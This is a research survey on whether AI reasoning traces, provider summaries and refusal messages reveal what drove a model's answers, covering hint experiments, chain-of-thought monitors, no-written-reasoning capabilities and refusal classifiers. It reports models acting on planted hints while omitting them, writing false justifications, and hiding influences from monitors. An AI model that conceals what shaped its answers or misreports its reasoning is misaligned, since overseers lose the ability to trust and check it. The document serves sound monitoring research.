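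One of the measures in the wholesale study has this weakness. Bansal and colleagues counted how often a model connected its customers' falling orders with its own short deliveries, accepting evidence from either the notebook or the reasoning text. They found the connection in 69 of 323 quarters (21%). A run by DeepSeek's model could qualify through a remark anywhere in its raw trace, while a run by Astra could qualify only through its notebook or a summary. The overall figure is therefore probably too low, and comparing DeepSeek's model with the others on this measure would favor DeepSeek. The notebooks reduce this bias, because a model could use the insight the next morning only if it had written it down.

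### Summaries mistaken for raw traces

Researchers can make these corrections only if they know they are working with summaries, and some evidently don't. Two papers from 2026 describe Anthropic's output as raw reasoning.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find errors in a chain of thought. An appendix lists what seven providers disclosed as of March 2026. For Claude Opus 4, it lists "raw reasoning" through the API and a summary in the chat interface. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of governing AI systems while they are in use. It also lists three display modes for Claude's thinking, one of which, "enabled", supposedly returns the raw chain of thought. Ansari took this list from vendor pages saved on 22 May 2026.

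Anthropic's documentation contradicts both papers. In the November 2026 version, "enabled" is a value of a different setting, which turns thinking on, and no display setting returns the raw trace. This version is later than both papers, so the rules could have been different in the spring. But in October 2025 Anthropic was still sending customers who needed the full output of Claude 4 models to its sales team. The papers would be right only if Anthropic started returning raw traces to everyone during the winter and then stopped, which is much less likely than a misreading of the documentation.

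Anthropic's summaries are easy to mistake for raw reasoning. Chen and colleagues define raw reasoning as a trace that a model generates and that arrives in its own field, such as one named "thinking", where a developer's program can read it. The summaries fit this definition because they arrive in a "thinking" field and a model writes them, although it is a different model from the one that did the reasoning. The definition relies on how the provider packages the text, which doesn't show which model wrote it. On the older Claude models, whose summaries open in more detail, a short example can also look very much like a verbatim trace.

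The error affects some conclusions more than others. Ansari's rating of chain-of-thought monitoring as deployable today still holds, because the definition behind it covers summaries as well as raw traces. The claim that Anthropic "chose transparency" while OpenAI chose abstraction is wrong, since both companies return summaries. Chen and colleagues point out that their tool also works on summaries, with less detail. But the summarizer may introduce errors that weren't in the raw trace, or leave out errors that were.

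Outsiders can check for this mistake by comparing the number of thinking tokens billed with the number in the text they receive. If they are billed for 5,000 tokens and the text has 1,000, the text isn't the full trace. Matching counts are consistent with a raw trace but don't prove that the text is one.

### How readers misread reasoning text

Even a raw trace can mislead readers. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a trace influence later ones. They determined the correct answers by comparing what a model writes with what it would have written if an earlier step had been different. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

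The researchers then looked only at questions on which participants largely agreed with each other, and took the majority's choice as the answer. Accuracy rose to just 42%. People who read a trace can therefore agree on a story about it that is wrong. This matters for research practice, because studies often have two people label the same text and present their agreement as a sign that the labels are sound. High agreement shows that the text suggests the same story to both readers. It is better evidence for simple labels, such as whether a trace mentions a test at all, than for claims about which thought led to which. (Whether the stated reasoning drives the answer is a further question, which experiments on the models themselves have to settle.)

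Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to work through a trace that contained errors and describe their difficulties. Several found the text too long and wanted a summary. Four could not connect premises to conclusions because the reasoning contained branches, self-corrections and backtracking. This small survey collected opinions and did not measure accuracy, but it points to a trade-off. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may lose the same backtracking and self-correction that confused these users.

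In one of Chen's case studies, a participant used the tool to examine a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a sports player's statistics. The model first qualified its figures with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", later repeated them without the qualification, and eventually treated them as established, although it had found no new evidence. A summary that kept only the last version would accurately report where the reasoning ended but omit that the figures began as a guess.

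Researchers increasingly use language models to read traces, but these models can miss errors when they are told that a wrong answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested seven models on 82 physics solutions that other models had written and that ended in a wrong answer. When the seven models were told that this wrong answer was certified as correct, the share of solutions in which they reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer.

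In 177 cases, a model working without any answer had located the first error exactly. The same model approved 98 of those 177 solutions when it received the false certificate, and two when it received the true answer. Conversely, when given a false answer that conflicted with a sound solution, the models usually blamed a specific step in the middle of the reasoning, where human annotators had found nothing wrong.

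An outsider normally receives a summary together with the answer. If the answer looks right, a model judging the reasoning will tend to approve it, so its approval partly reflects the answer. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the answer before the judge reads the reasoning. The experiment used false certificates to expose the effect, so the size of these shifts does not show how often judges are wrong in ordinary use.

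### A controlled test of summarizers

Researchers could separate the summarizer's errors from the model's by summarizing traces they can already read. Open-weight models make the experiment fairly cheap.

The researchers would first collect raw traces and mark the content they care about, such as expressions of doubt, abandoned attempts, mentions of a test and stated reasons for a decision. They would do this before any summaries were written, so that the summaries could not influence what they looked for. A second model would then summarize every trace under instructions the researchers wrote. They might ask for the key ideas in a few lines in one version, and for all uncertainty to be kept in another. Because each trace would go through both versions, any difference between the results would come from the instructions.

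Graders would then search the summaries for each kind of content without seeing the answers or the earlier marks. The researchers could pair some summaries with the wrong trace to learn how often graders find a match that isn't there. With about 385 examples of each kind of content, they could estimate how often the summarizer keeps it, with a margin of error of five percentage points. Inventions are rarer and need a larger sample. At the 0.35% rate in the wholesale study, 10,000 summaries would contain about 35 inventions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third of its value.

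A second stage would test readers, with one group answering Levy's questions about influence from the raw traces and another from the summaries. The result is hard to predict. A summary might help people follow the argument, or it might obscure the step that mattered and leave them more confident in a wrong explanation.

Applying the results to Claude or GPT would still require an assumption about the summarizer, because outsiders do not know what instructions Anthropic or OpenAI gives it. Researchers could make the assumption less arbitrary by using the billed length of the hidden reasoning to tune their own summarizer until it shortens text by the same factor. Two summarizers that match in this way may still omit different things, so it would be worth trying several and reporting the range of results.

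A good pilot would run ordinary summarizers on the 43 DeepSeek traces that explained a stocking decision. If most of the summaries omit the explanation, then summarizing alone can produce a result like the 0 out of 91 for OpenAI's models. If most of them keep it, the cause is more likely to be OpenAI's raw traces or something unusual about its summarizer.

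## Experiments on whether the full reasoning trace shows what drove the answer

Even a summary that kept everything in the raw trace and added nothing would not show an outsider whether the model had written down what made it choose its answer. Researchers have tried to measure how often traces omit the real reason, mostly by giving a model a reason for its answer that they control and then looking for it in the trace.

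### Planted hints

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a Stanford professor favors option A. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option and count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases mention the hint.

Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the hint probably caused most of the switches. A few would have happened anyway, a problem that Fu and colleagues put bounds on. If a trace supports option A without mentioning the professor, it omits something that mattered. A mention is harder to interpret, because a model can bring up the professor, dismiss him, and still choose his answer for reasons missing from the trace. The experiment can therefore prove that a trace is incomplete, but a high score doesn't rule out omissions.

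Much of the later work builds on the version of this experiment in Anthropic's April 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorized access to a system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a trace's length and detail are not evidence that it discloses what influenced the answer.

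Anthropic then trained models on questions where choosing the hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. Training on difficult math and programming problems, where reasoning is more useful, at first made models mention hints more often, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

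These rates affect how much an outsider could learn even from full access. The earlier worked example assumed that a model that suspects it is being tested says so in 60% of its raw traces. If the true rate were 25%, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used, a raw trace without a mention would lower the researcher's probability from 10% to 7.8%. That is only slightly lower than the 8.4% that followed from a mediocre summary without a mention in the original example.

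Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are now old models, and Anthropic listed several weaknesses in the experiment. Real tasks rarely come with hints, and multiple-choice quizzes are unlike most of the work people give models. Anthropic also noted that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Much of the later debate is about this last point.

### What counts as a mention

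Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When the prompt only told the models to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and been influenced by them, the models confirmed seeing one in 99.4% of cases. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

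The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. Across the main experiment, models gave the hinted answer in only 22% of trials. The follow-up question is also leading, and a model can reread the conversation before replying, so a "yes" shows only that it can find the hint when asked. When Mehta instructed models to check questions for hints but included none, they still reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials.

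Mehta's own counts don't fit together either. If the confirmation rates are right, only about 33 trials can have ended in a denial. But the table of outcomes has 317 trials in which a model followed the hint silently and then denied it, against 65 in which it admitted it. Perhaps many models admitted noticing the hint and denied that it had influenced them, since the question asked about both. In that case the figure for admissions would say little about what drove the answers. (Asking a model why it refused a request runs into much the same difficulty.)

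GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of mention in Mehta's study, 2.0%, but OpenAI doesn't release raw traces, so this figure must describe the explanation that GPT-5.2 wrote for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found that a model's explanation and its trace can differ a great deal. Young took 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the trace and the explanation separately for words associated with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

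| Where hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The gap between traces and answers was largest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, where 93% of the traces contained a hint word and none of the 819 answers did. If OpenAI's hosted models behave like this open one, outsiders who read only their answers miss important evidence that the traces contain.

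Young's method is crude, however. The word list for one type of hint includes "source", and the list for another includes "evaluation". In a trace of several thousand tokens, words like these can easily turn up for other reasons. For hints that cite a professor's opinion, the keyword search found that about 97% of the traces or answers acknowledged the hint. In a companion study of the same data, Young had used a language model to judge the reasoning, and it rated 54% of these cases as faithful. The two rates can differ because a word search counts any mention of the professor, while a judge can check whether the trace admits that the professor's opinion affected the answer.

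Rates also depend on the kind of hint. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged a correct hint written as an equation more than 80% of the time, a hint that appealed to pleasing the user 17% to 47% of the time, and a leaked answer only 1% to 3% of the time. A model therefore has no single faithfulness score, and a researcher who reports a score needs to specify the hint, the text and the counting method behind it.

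### Cues from tools and passing remarks

Models that work as agents get most of their information from emails, files and search results that the user may never have read. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether the source of information affects what models write. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's political leaning or some other preference. They compared putting this evidence in the user's message with returning the same text as the result of a tool call.

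They required the trace to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than requiring a mention. To avoid counting opinions the model would have given anyway, they kept only cases in which it took no firm position without the cue. One judge read the trace without the answer, and another read the answer without the trace.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a short profile stated it. The models could read the cues well enough, since each of the 11 that Gema and colleagues tested in a separate task identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time. A second judge, from another company, gave higher disclosure rates for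 every model, but the differences between the conditions remained.

A simple formula connects these rates to the risk for someone who relies on the trace. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and V is the share of those whose traces record the decision, then the share of all answers that follow the cue without any record is

F × (1 − V).

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of their traces record the decision, 20% of all answers are tailored without a record. A system prompt can lower either V or F without changing the other, so researchers need both numbers to know whether an instruction helped. Gema and colleagues prompted models to attribute relevant information to its source. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the cue was in the user's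 message.

Outsiders are especially badly placed here, because requests that involve tools are also the ones for which OpenAI's summaries often go missing.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, also varied how the influence was delivered. In one version, a user choosing between two flights might remark in passing that one airline has drawn criticism for its labor practices. In the matched version, the user tells the model to act on this and to conceal that it did so. A GPT-5 monitor, which had been told exactly which detail to look for, read the reasoning in the cases where the model's behavior had shifted. The table gives the share of those cases in which the monitor found the influence. The last column gives the results with a system prompt added, of the kind a developer might use to keep a model focused on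 relevant facts.

| Task | Direct instruction | Passing remark or pattern | Same, with focusing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the position of earlier answers | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
| Choice of programming library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

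When a model is told to conceal something, that instruction tends to appear in the trace because the model discusses its instructions there. A passing remark contains no instruction to discuss, so it is less likely to appear. Tests that order a model to hide something may therefore overestimate how much traces reveal in ordinary use, where most influences are more like passing remarks.

The focusing prompts are the most useful part of this study for developers who build on these models. For everyday choices, telling the model to focus on factors such as price and timing barely reduced how often the remark changed its decision, but the monitor detected the influence in a third as many cases. A developer who checked the prompt by reading traces would mistakenly conclude that it had worked.

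Three of the seven models were Claude models, for which the monitor could read only Anthropic's summaries. Their low detection rates therefore don't separate what Claude left out from what the summarizer left out. Detection rates fell in the same way for most of the open-weight models, which don't have this problem, so summaries can't explain the whole effect.

### Checks against the network itself

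Even when a trace mentions an influence, it may not describe how that influence worked. Researchers with an open-weight model can look for the influence in its activations, as Li and colleagues did in the two case studies whose juries and monitors were discussed earlier.

One of them used the Stanford professor again. DeepSeek-14B correctly answered that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage, but it switched when the prompt added that a professor endorsed an answer about trade routes. The monitor's perfect score came from 22 such cases, and the model had switched its answer in half of them. A monitor that saw only the final answer would have scored just as well. About 73% of the traces in the selected set mentioned the professor.

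Li and colleagues tried to find where in the network the professor's hint had its effect by copying activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. If one place carried the influence, overwriting it should have restored the original answer in the cases where the answer had switched, and had less effect in the others. They ran seven such tests. One scan gave a promising result, but it disappeared when they tested the selected places directly and on new cases. The influence may be spread across the network, or the method may be too weak to find it. Either way, they do not know whether the mentions in the traces correspond to what happened inside the network.

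The other case study, on security flaws in code, first used simple classifiers called probes to detect from the model's activations whether a trace contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did this quite accurately, but the model had the text of the trace as input when Li and colleagues recorded the activations, and a classifier that read only the text did about as well. They then removed from the activations the component that the probe had used to detect the step of identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random component. This is some evidence that the step in the trace had a counterpart in the network that affected the answer, but the difference from random removal is small.

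The jury that graded these analyses scored below the baseline, and most of its mistakes were accepting incorrect analyses. Across the three models under study, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote code in support of each claim, it accepted almost nothing. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained enough information for a sufficiently competent reader. A monitor can fail because of its own limitations, so its failure alone doesn't show that the trace was unfaithful.

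### When the model has to write

Critics of hint experiments accept most of these results but dispute what follows from them. A model that can recognize a professor's opinion and act on it at once doesn't need to write about it, but it may be unable to carry out a twenty-step plan without writing down intermediate steps. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish traces that rationalize an answer from traces in which the model does its computation, and argue that a trace is useful for monitoring if it lets a reader catch the behavior. A trace can be incomplete as an explanation and still be enough for that. Young reports that METR, a research organization that tests AI models, similarly argued in August 2025 that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful.

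The strongest evidence comes from Emmons and colleagues, who made hints hard to use by requiring several steps of arithmetic. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, cases in which the model used the hint without attributing its answer to it disappeared.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried this with the airlines. They replaced a remark that an airline had mistreated its workers with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, and that second company once paid a fine for withholding overtime. They first checked that each model could connect the airline to the offence with written reasoning but mostly failed without it. With these chains, the monitor found the influence in 51% of cases, up from 12% for the same facts in simple form. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 6% to 76%. The monitor read only summaries of Opus's reasoning,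 so Anthropic's summarizer evidently preserves an influence when much of the trace is about it.

The argument therefore holds only in part. Nearly half of the influences went undetected even when the model needed to write out its reasoning, and models differ in how much work forces them to do so. Chains of six links were enough for most of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15.

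A second reason to trust traces somewhat is that a model that can't control what it writes can't easily keep a thought out of its trace. Duzan and Cooper Stickland cite a March 2026 study, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, which found that reasoning models struggled to follow restrictions on the content of their chains of thought. This makes deliberate omission harder, but it doesn't help detect influences like the passing remark, which never reached the text.

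Another type of experiment tests directly whether the answer depends on the trace. Researchers cut the trace short, introduce errors or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. Young describes early work of this kind by Lanham and colleagues (2023), in which models could often reach the right answer even after such damage. Young also describes more recent work suggesting that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing. These experiments require control over the trace, so they are impractical for outsiders on OpenAI's hosted models, where editing an earlier message discards the reasoning after it.

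### Reasoning without writing

If traces are informative because models need to write out their reasoning, they will become less informative as that need shrinks. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from several AI companies and other organizations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to read models' reasoning useful, imperfect and possibly fragile. In the autumn of 2026, some of these researchers argued over whether that chance was already disappearing.

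OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" (Semafor, *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate*, 2026). The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Both had signed the position paper (TNW, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026), which asked companies to measure how well others could monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results.

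Part of the dispute was about the model's design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reported that experts were alarmed by a method OpenAI had used to make Astra more efficient. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, identifies the method as recurrent depth, which means passing activations through some of the network's layers more than once before producing a token. This lets a model do more computation between one written token and the next. According to the commentary, Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal. It also raises the concern that competitors could give up on readable reasoning because they wrongly believe OpenAI has, which seems to be Pachocki's worry too.

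The measurements support Greenblatt on the narrower question of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published its results in December in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures for mathematics. Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best previously tested model.

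*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, another LessWrong post, reports a wider test. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. The researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of problems with its reasoning turned down, and confirmed from the token counts that it had produced no hidden reasoning. They estimated its time horizon without written reasoning at between eight minutes and an hour, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028.

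The estimate for Astra is uncertain because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the problem sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate from two and a half hours to about 19 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of two to four hours, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. The objection is a good one, but it implies a longer horizon, which would be worse for anyone who relies on traces.

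A single number also hides how uneven the results are:

| Accuracy without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Looking up a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra presumably still has to write out steps to solve a sudoku, so its trace should contain much of the work. But in the third row, Astra followed chains of up to ten links without writing and without an error, so the six-link chains in the airline experiment, which forced most of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's models to write, might not force Astra to.

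When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to a competition problem, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, so the gain must come from the extra computation the network can do over the added tokens. Ordinary reasoning text may work partly in this way too. If so, deleting a sentence from a trace could change the answer even if the sentence's content played no part in it, and experiments that cut traces short would overstate how much the content matters.

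All of these tests prevented Astra from writing. They show what it can leave out, but not how much it leaves out when it is free to write, or whether what it writes is accurate. Outsiders can learn a little about how much it leaves out, because OpenAI reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens for every request. If Astra solves a hard problem with a few dozen reasoning tokens, the raw trace must be very short. If the summary lacks detail, that is then because of the short trace and not the summarizer, and publishing the full trace would reveal little more about how Astra found the answer.

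## What a refusal message reveals about why a model refused

When a model declines a request, an outsider often sees only a sentence or two saying that it can't help, with no reasoning trace or summary. This message may not be the model's account of its own decision, because several mechanisms can produce the same message. Some of them may do so without the model generating any tokens.

### Four ways to get the same message

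A model may refuse because it was trained to decline certain requests, in which case it writes the refusal one token at a time like any other answer. The refusal may also come from a classifier, a separate program that checks text for forbidden content. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor both the model's input and its output. Or the operator, the business that built a product on the model, may have written a system prompt, which users normally can't see, instructing the model to avoid certain subjects. Finally, the provider may pass a declined request to a different model, and the user then receives that model's answer or refusal.

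In a chat window these can all look alike. The API shows more, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explain.

| Mechanism | What Anthropic's API returns | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Ordinary text | The same model also refuses when it has no system prompt |
| Classifier | The stop reason "refusal", with no text or with text that breaks off | The stop reason itself |
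| Operator's instruction | Ordinary text | The same model answers when it has no system prompt |
| Rerouting | A response from another model | The name of the responding model and the list of attempts |

(The stop reason is a field that records why the model stopped generating. Requests that fail an input or copyright check produce an error code instead.)

If a refusal shows zero output tokens, as Anthropic's sample refusal does, the model wrote no reasoning before the classifier stopped the request, because hidden reasoning counts as output. If the response breaks off after a few sentences, something in the model's output probably triggered the classifier, although a slow check of the request could look the same.

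A classifier refusal may also contain no text for the user to read, so Anthropic advises developers to write their own message for these cases. The refusal message a user sees may therefore be one that the app's developer wrote in advance.

When a request is rerouted, a marker in the response normally shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour afterwards, however, the conversation's turns can go straight to the substitute model, and Anthropic adds no marker to those turns because no model declined them. A researcher who looks only for the marker would attribute the substitute's answers to the original model. The list of attempts still shows which model answered. Timing is less reliable because a busy server can delay the start of a response just as rerouting does.

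Operators' instructions are the hardest to detect, because the model expresses them in its own words. Merely describing a setting may have little effect. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) used GPT-5 to write system prompts meant to push a model towards refusing, for example by saying that the user was an assistant for a children's homework program. These prompts very rarely turned an answer into a refusal. A direct order to avoid a subject would probably work much better.

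### The provider's category

When one of Anthropic's classifiers declines a request, the response includes a field called `stop_details.category`, which names the policy area. It has five possible values: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm", "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms". It can also be empty if the refusal fits no named category.

This field is the provider's report of which rule triggered the refusal. It comes from the system that stopped the request, so it is better evidence of the cause than an explanation that a model composes afterwards. The provider could still use the field to give a pretext instead of the real reason. The field also comes with a sentence of explanation, but in Anthropic's example this only restates the category.

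Even if the stated category is the real reason for a refusal, it doesn't establish that the request was harmful. Anthropic warns that legitimate work can trigger four of the five categories, all except "reasoning_extraction". Its billing rules roughly indicate how much it trusts each category. It charges for refusals that arrive before any output in the "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" categories, where it measures few false positives, but not in "cyber" or "general_harms". A "cyber" refusal is therefore weaker evidence about what the user wanted than a "bio" refusal. The "frontier_llm" category isn't about safety. It covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, so a researcher who counts all classifier refusals as safety refusals would overstate the number.

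The value "reasoning_extraction" is the most likely to affect people who study reasoning. It applies to requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. Anthropic's help pages, which list the same three billed categories under slightly different names, call the corresponding classifier "distillation". The rule evidently exists to stop copying. Because the classifier responds to what the request asks for, readers can't infer anything from a refusal about what the reasoning contained.

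The wording that triggers this category may also come from someone other than the user. Anthropic tells developers to check their system prompts and tool descriptions, because a template that asks for a "reasoning" field can trigger it. Researchers who ask several companies' models to write out their reasoning may lose some of Claude's responses this way, and they should report those as missing rather than as ordinary refusals. They may still ask Claude for a short explanation of its answer, but the explanation is Tier IV evidence.

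Older records contain less information. In September 2025, Anthropic returned only the stop reason, with no message or category, so a log from that time can show that a classifier intervened but not which policy it was enforcing.

### Reasons in the model's own words

When the model writes the refusal itself, it usually gives a reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the reasons in their refusals. Of these refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, harm or the law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules, and 1% claimed that the model was unable to do the task. (In 2% of all cases an API error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. The percentages leave these out.)

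The study measured the wording of refusals, which varies a lot between models that received the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B cut its share of refusals without a reason from 18% to 9%. Wording has also changed over time. Models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. These differences probably come more from how companies train their models to talk than from what makes the models refuse.

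Some models announced a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, or agreed to help and then didn't supply it. The researchers therefore classified each response by what it delivered. Anyone who counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" will misclassify some of these responses.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that refusing is partly separate from having a particular reason to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the activations of open-weight models when they refuse for lack of knowledge and when they refuse on safety grounds. It concludes that both kinds share a commitment to refuse, which the model then specifies as knowledge-based or safety-based.

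### Censorship in open models

Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects. Many of these models are open-weight, so researchers can read the full trace behind a refusal and check whether the refusal comes from the model or from the company hosting it.

DeepSeek's R1 refuses questions on sensitive Chinese politics at least partly because of the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1 refuses them even when people run it on their own machines, where no company filter applies. By contrast, in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports when researchers used it through its Chinese developer, Moonshot, but answered all 20 through another host. This points to a filter on Moonshot's service.

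Blocking by the service and the model's own training can both cause refusals at once. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on factually grounded claims critical of China. Kimi K3's compliance rate was 64 percentage points lower on these than on harmless political claims. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 prompts with an error code before the model could answer. Those blocks can explain at most 27.5 points of the gap, so most of it must have another cause, presumably the model's training.

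Comparing hosts is an imperfect test, because two hosts may run different versions of a model. The search company Perplexity released a version of R1 trained to remove the censorship. The project page for *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* shows that this model answered a question about Tiananmen Square at full precision but refused when compressed. For a time, Perplexity's public service ran the compressed version.

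A refusal may also have nothing to do with the user's question. In the finance study, three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai. The researchers had supplied the company's annual report as background, and the likely trigger was a speech by Xi Jinping quoted in it. Someone who saw only the question and the refusal could not guess this.

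A model's visible reasoning sometimes contains what its answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares R1's reasoning with its final answers on 646 politically sensitive prompts. The answers often omitted or reworded sensitive content that appeared in the reasoning. For nearly all of the 99 most censored topics, the reasoning contained more words related to the prompt than the answer did. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning usually restates the question and can be much longer than the answer. The same count on harmless topics would show how much of the gap is due to censorship.

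In other cases the trace contains no reason either. When a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 refused sensitive questions, it often produced an empty reasoning block followed by an apology. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* reports that when an empty block was forced on 100 harmless questions, R1 refused only three. Skipping the reasoning is therefore not enough to cause a refusal. Publishing every trace would still leave the refusals with empty blocks unexplained.

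A claim of ignorance can also be false. Censored models sometimes deny or misstate facts about events such as the Tiananmen protests. But they must have the knowledge, because *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that the same models sometimes answer correctly.

### Whether models can report their own reasons

When a model is asked why it refused, its answer also needs checking. Researchers can check it by supplying the cause of the refusal themselves, as in the experiments with planted hints.

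*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Thought Injection. The researchers asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in that list more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a plausible version said that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned him. They used 50 such list requests and collected 30,000 explanations.

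| | Still named the item (extreme / plausible) | Disclosed the inserted reason (extreme / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Instead of the inserted reason, the models typically offered respectable ones, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

As in Mehta's study, the disclosure rates are somewhat too low because they include samples in which the model ignored the inserted sentence and named Einstein anyway. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that left the item out, its rate would be 63% rather than 35% for plausible reasons, but still only 7% for extreme ones.

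Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. They found that Qwen3-8B's activations during these explanations aligned with a pattern associated with flattering the user. The correlation reached 0.56, but that is the highest value across many items. Models are also trained not to repeat hateful text, which might account for much of the difference between the two kinds of reason. Whatever the explanation, a user who asked these models why they had left something out would usually have got a false answer.

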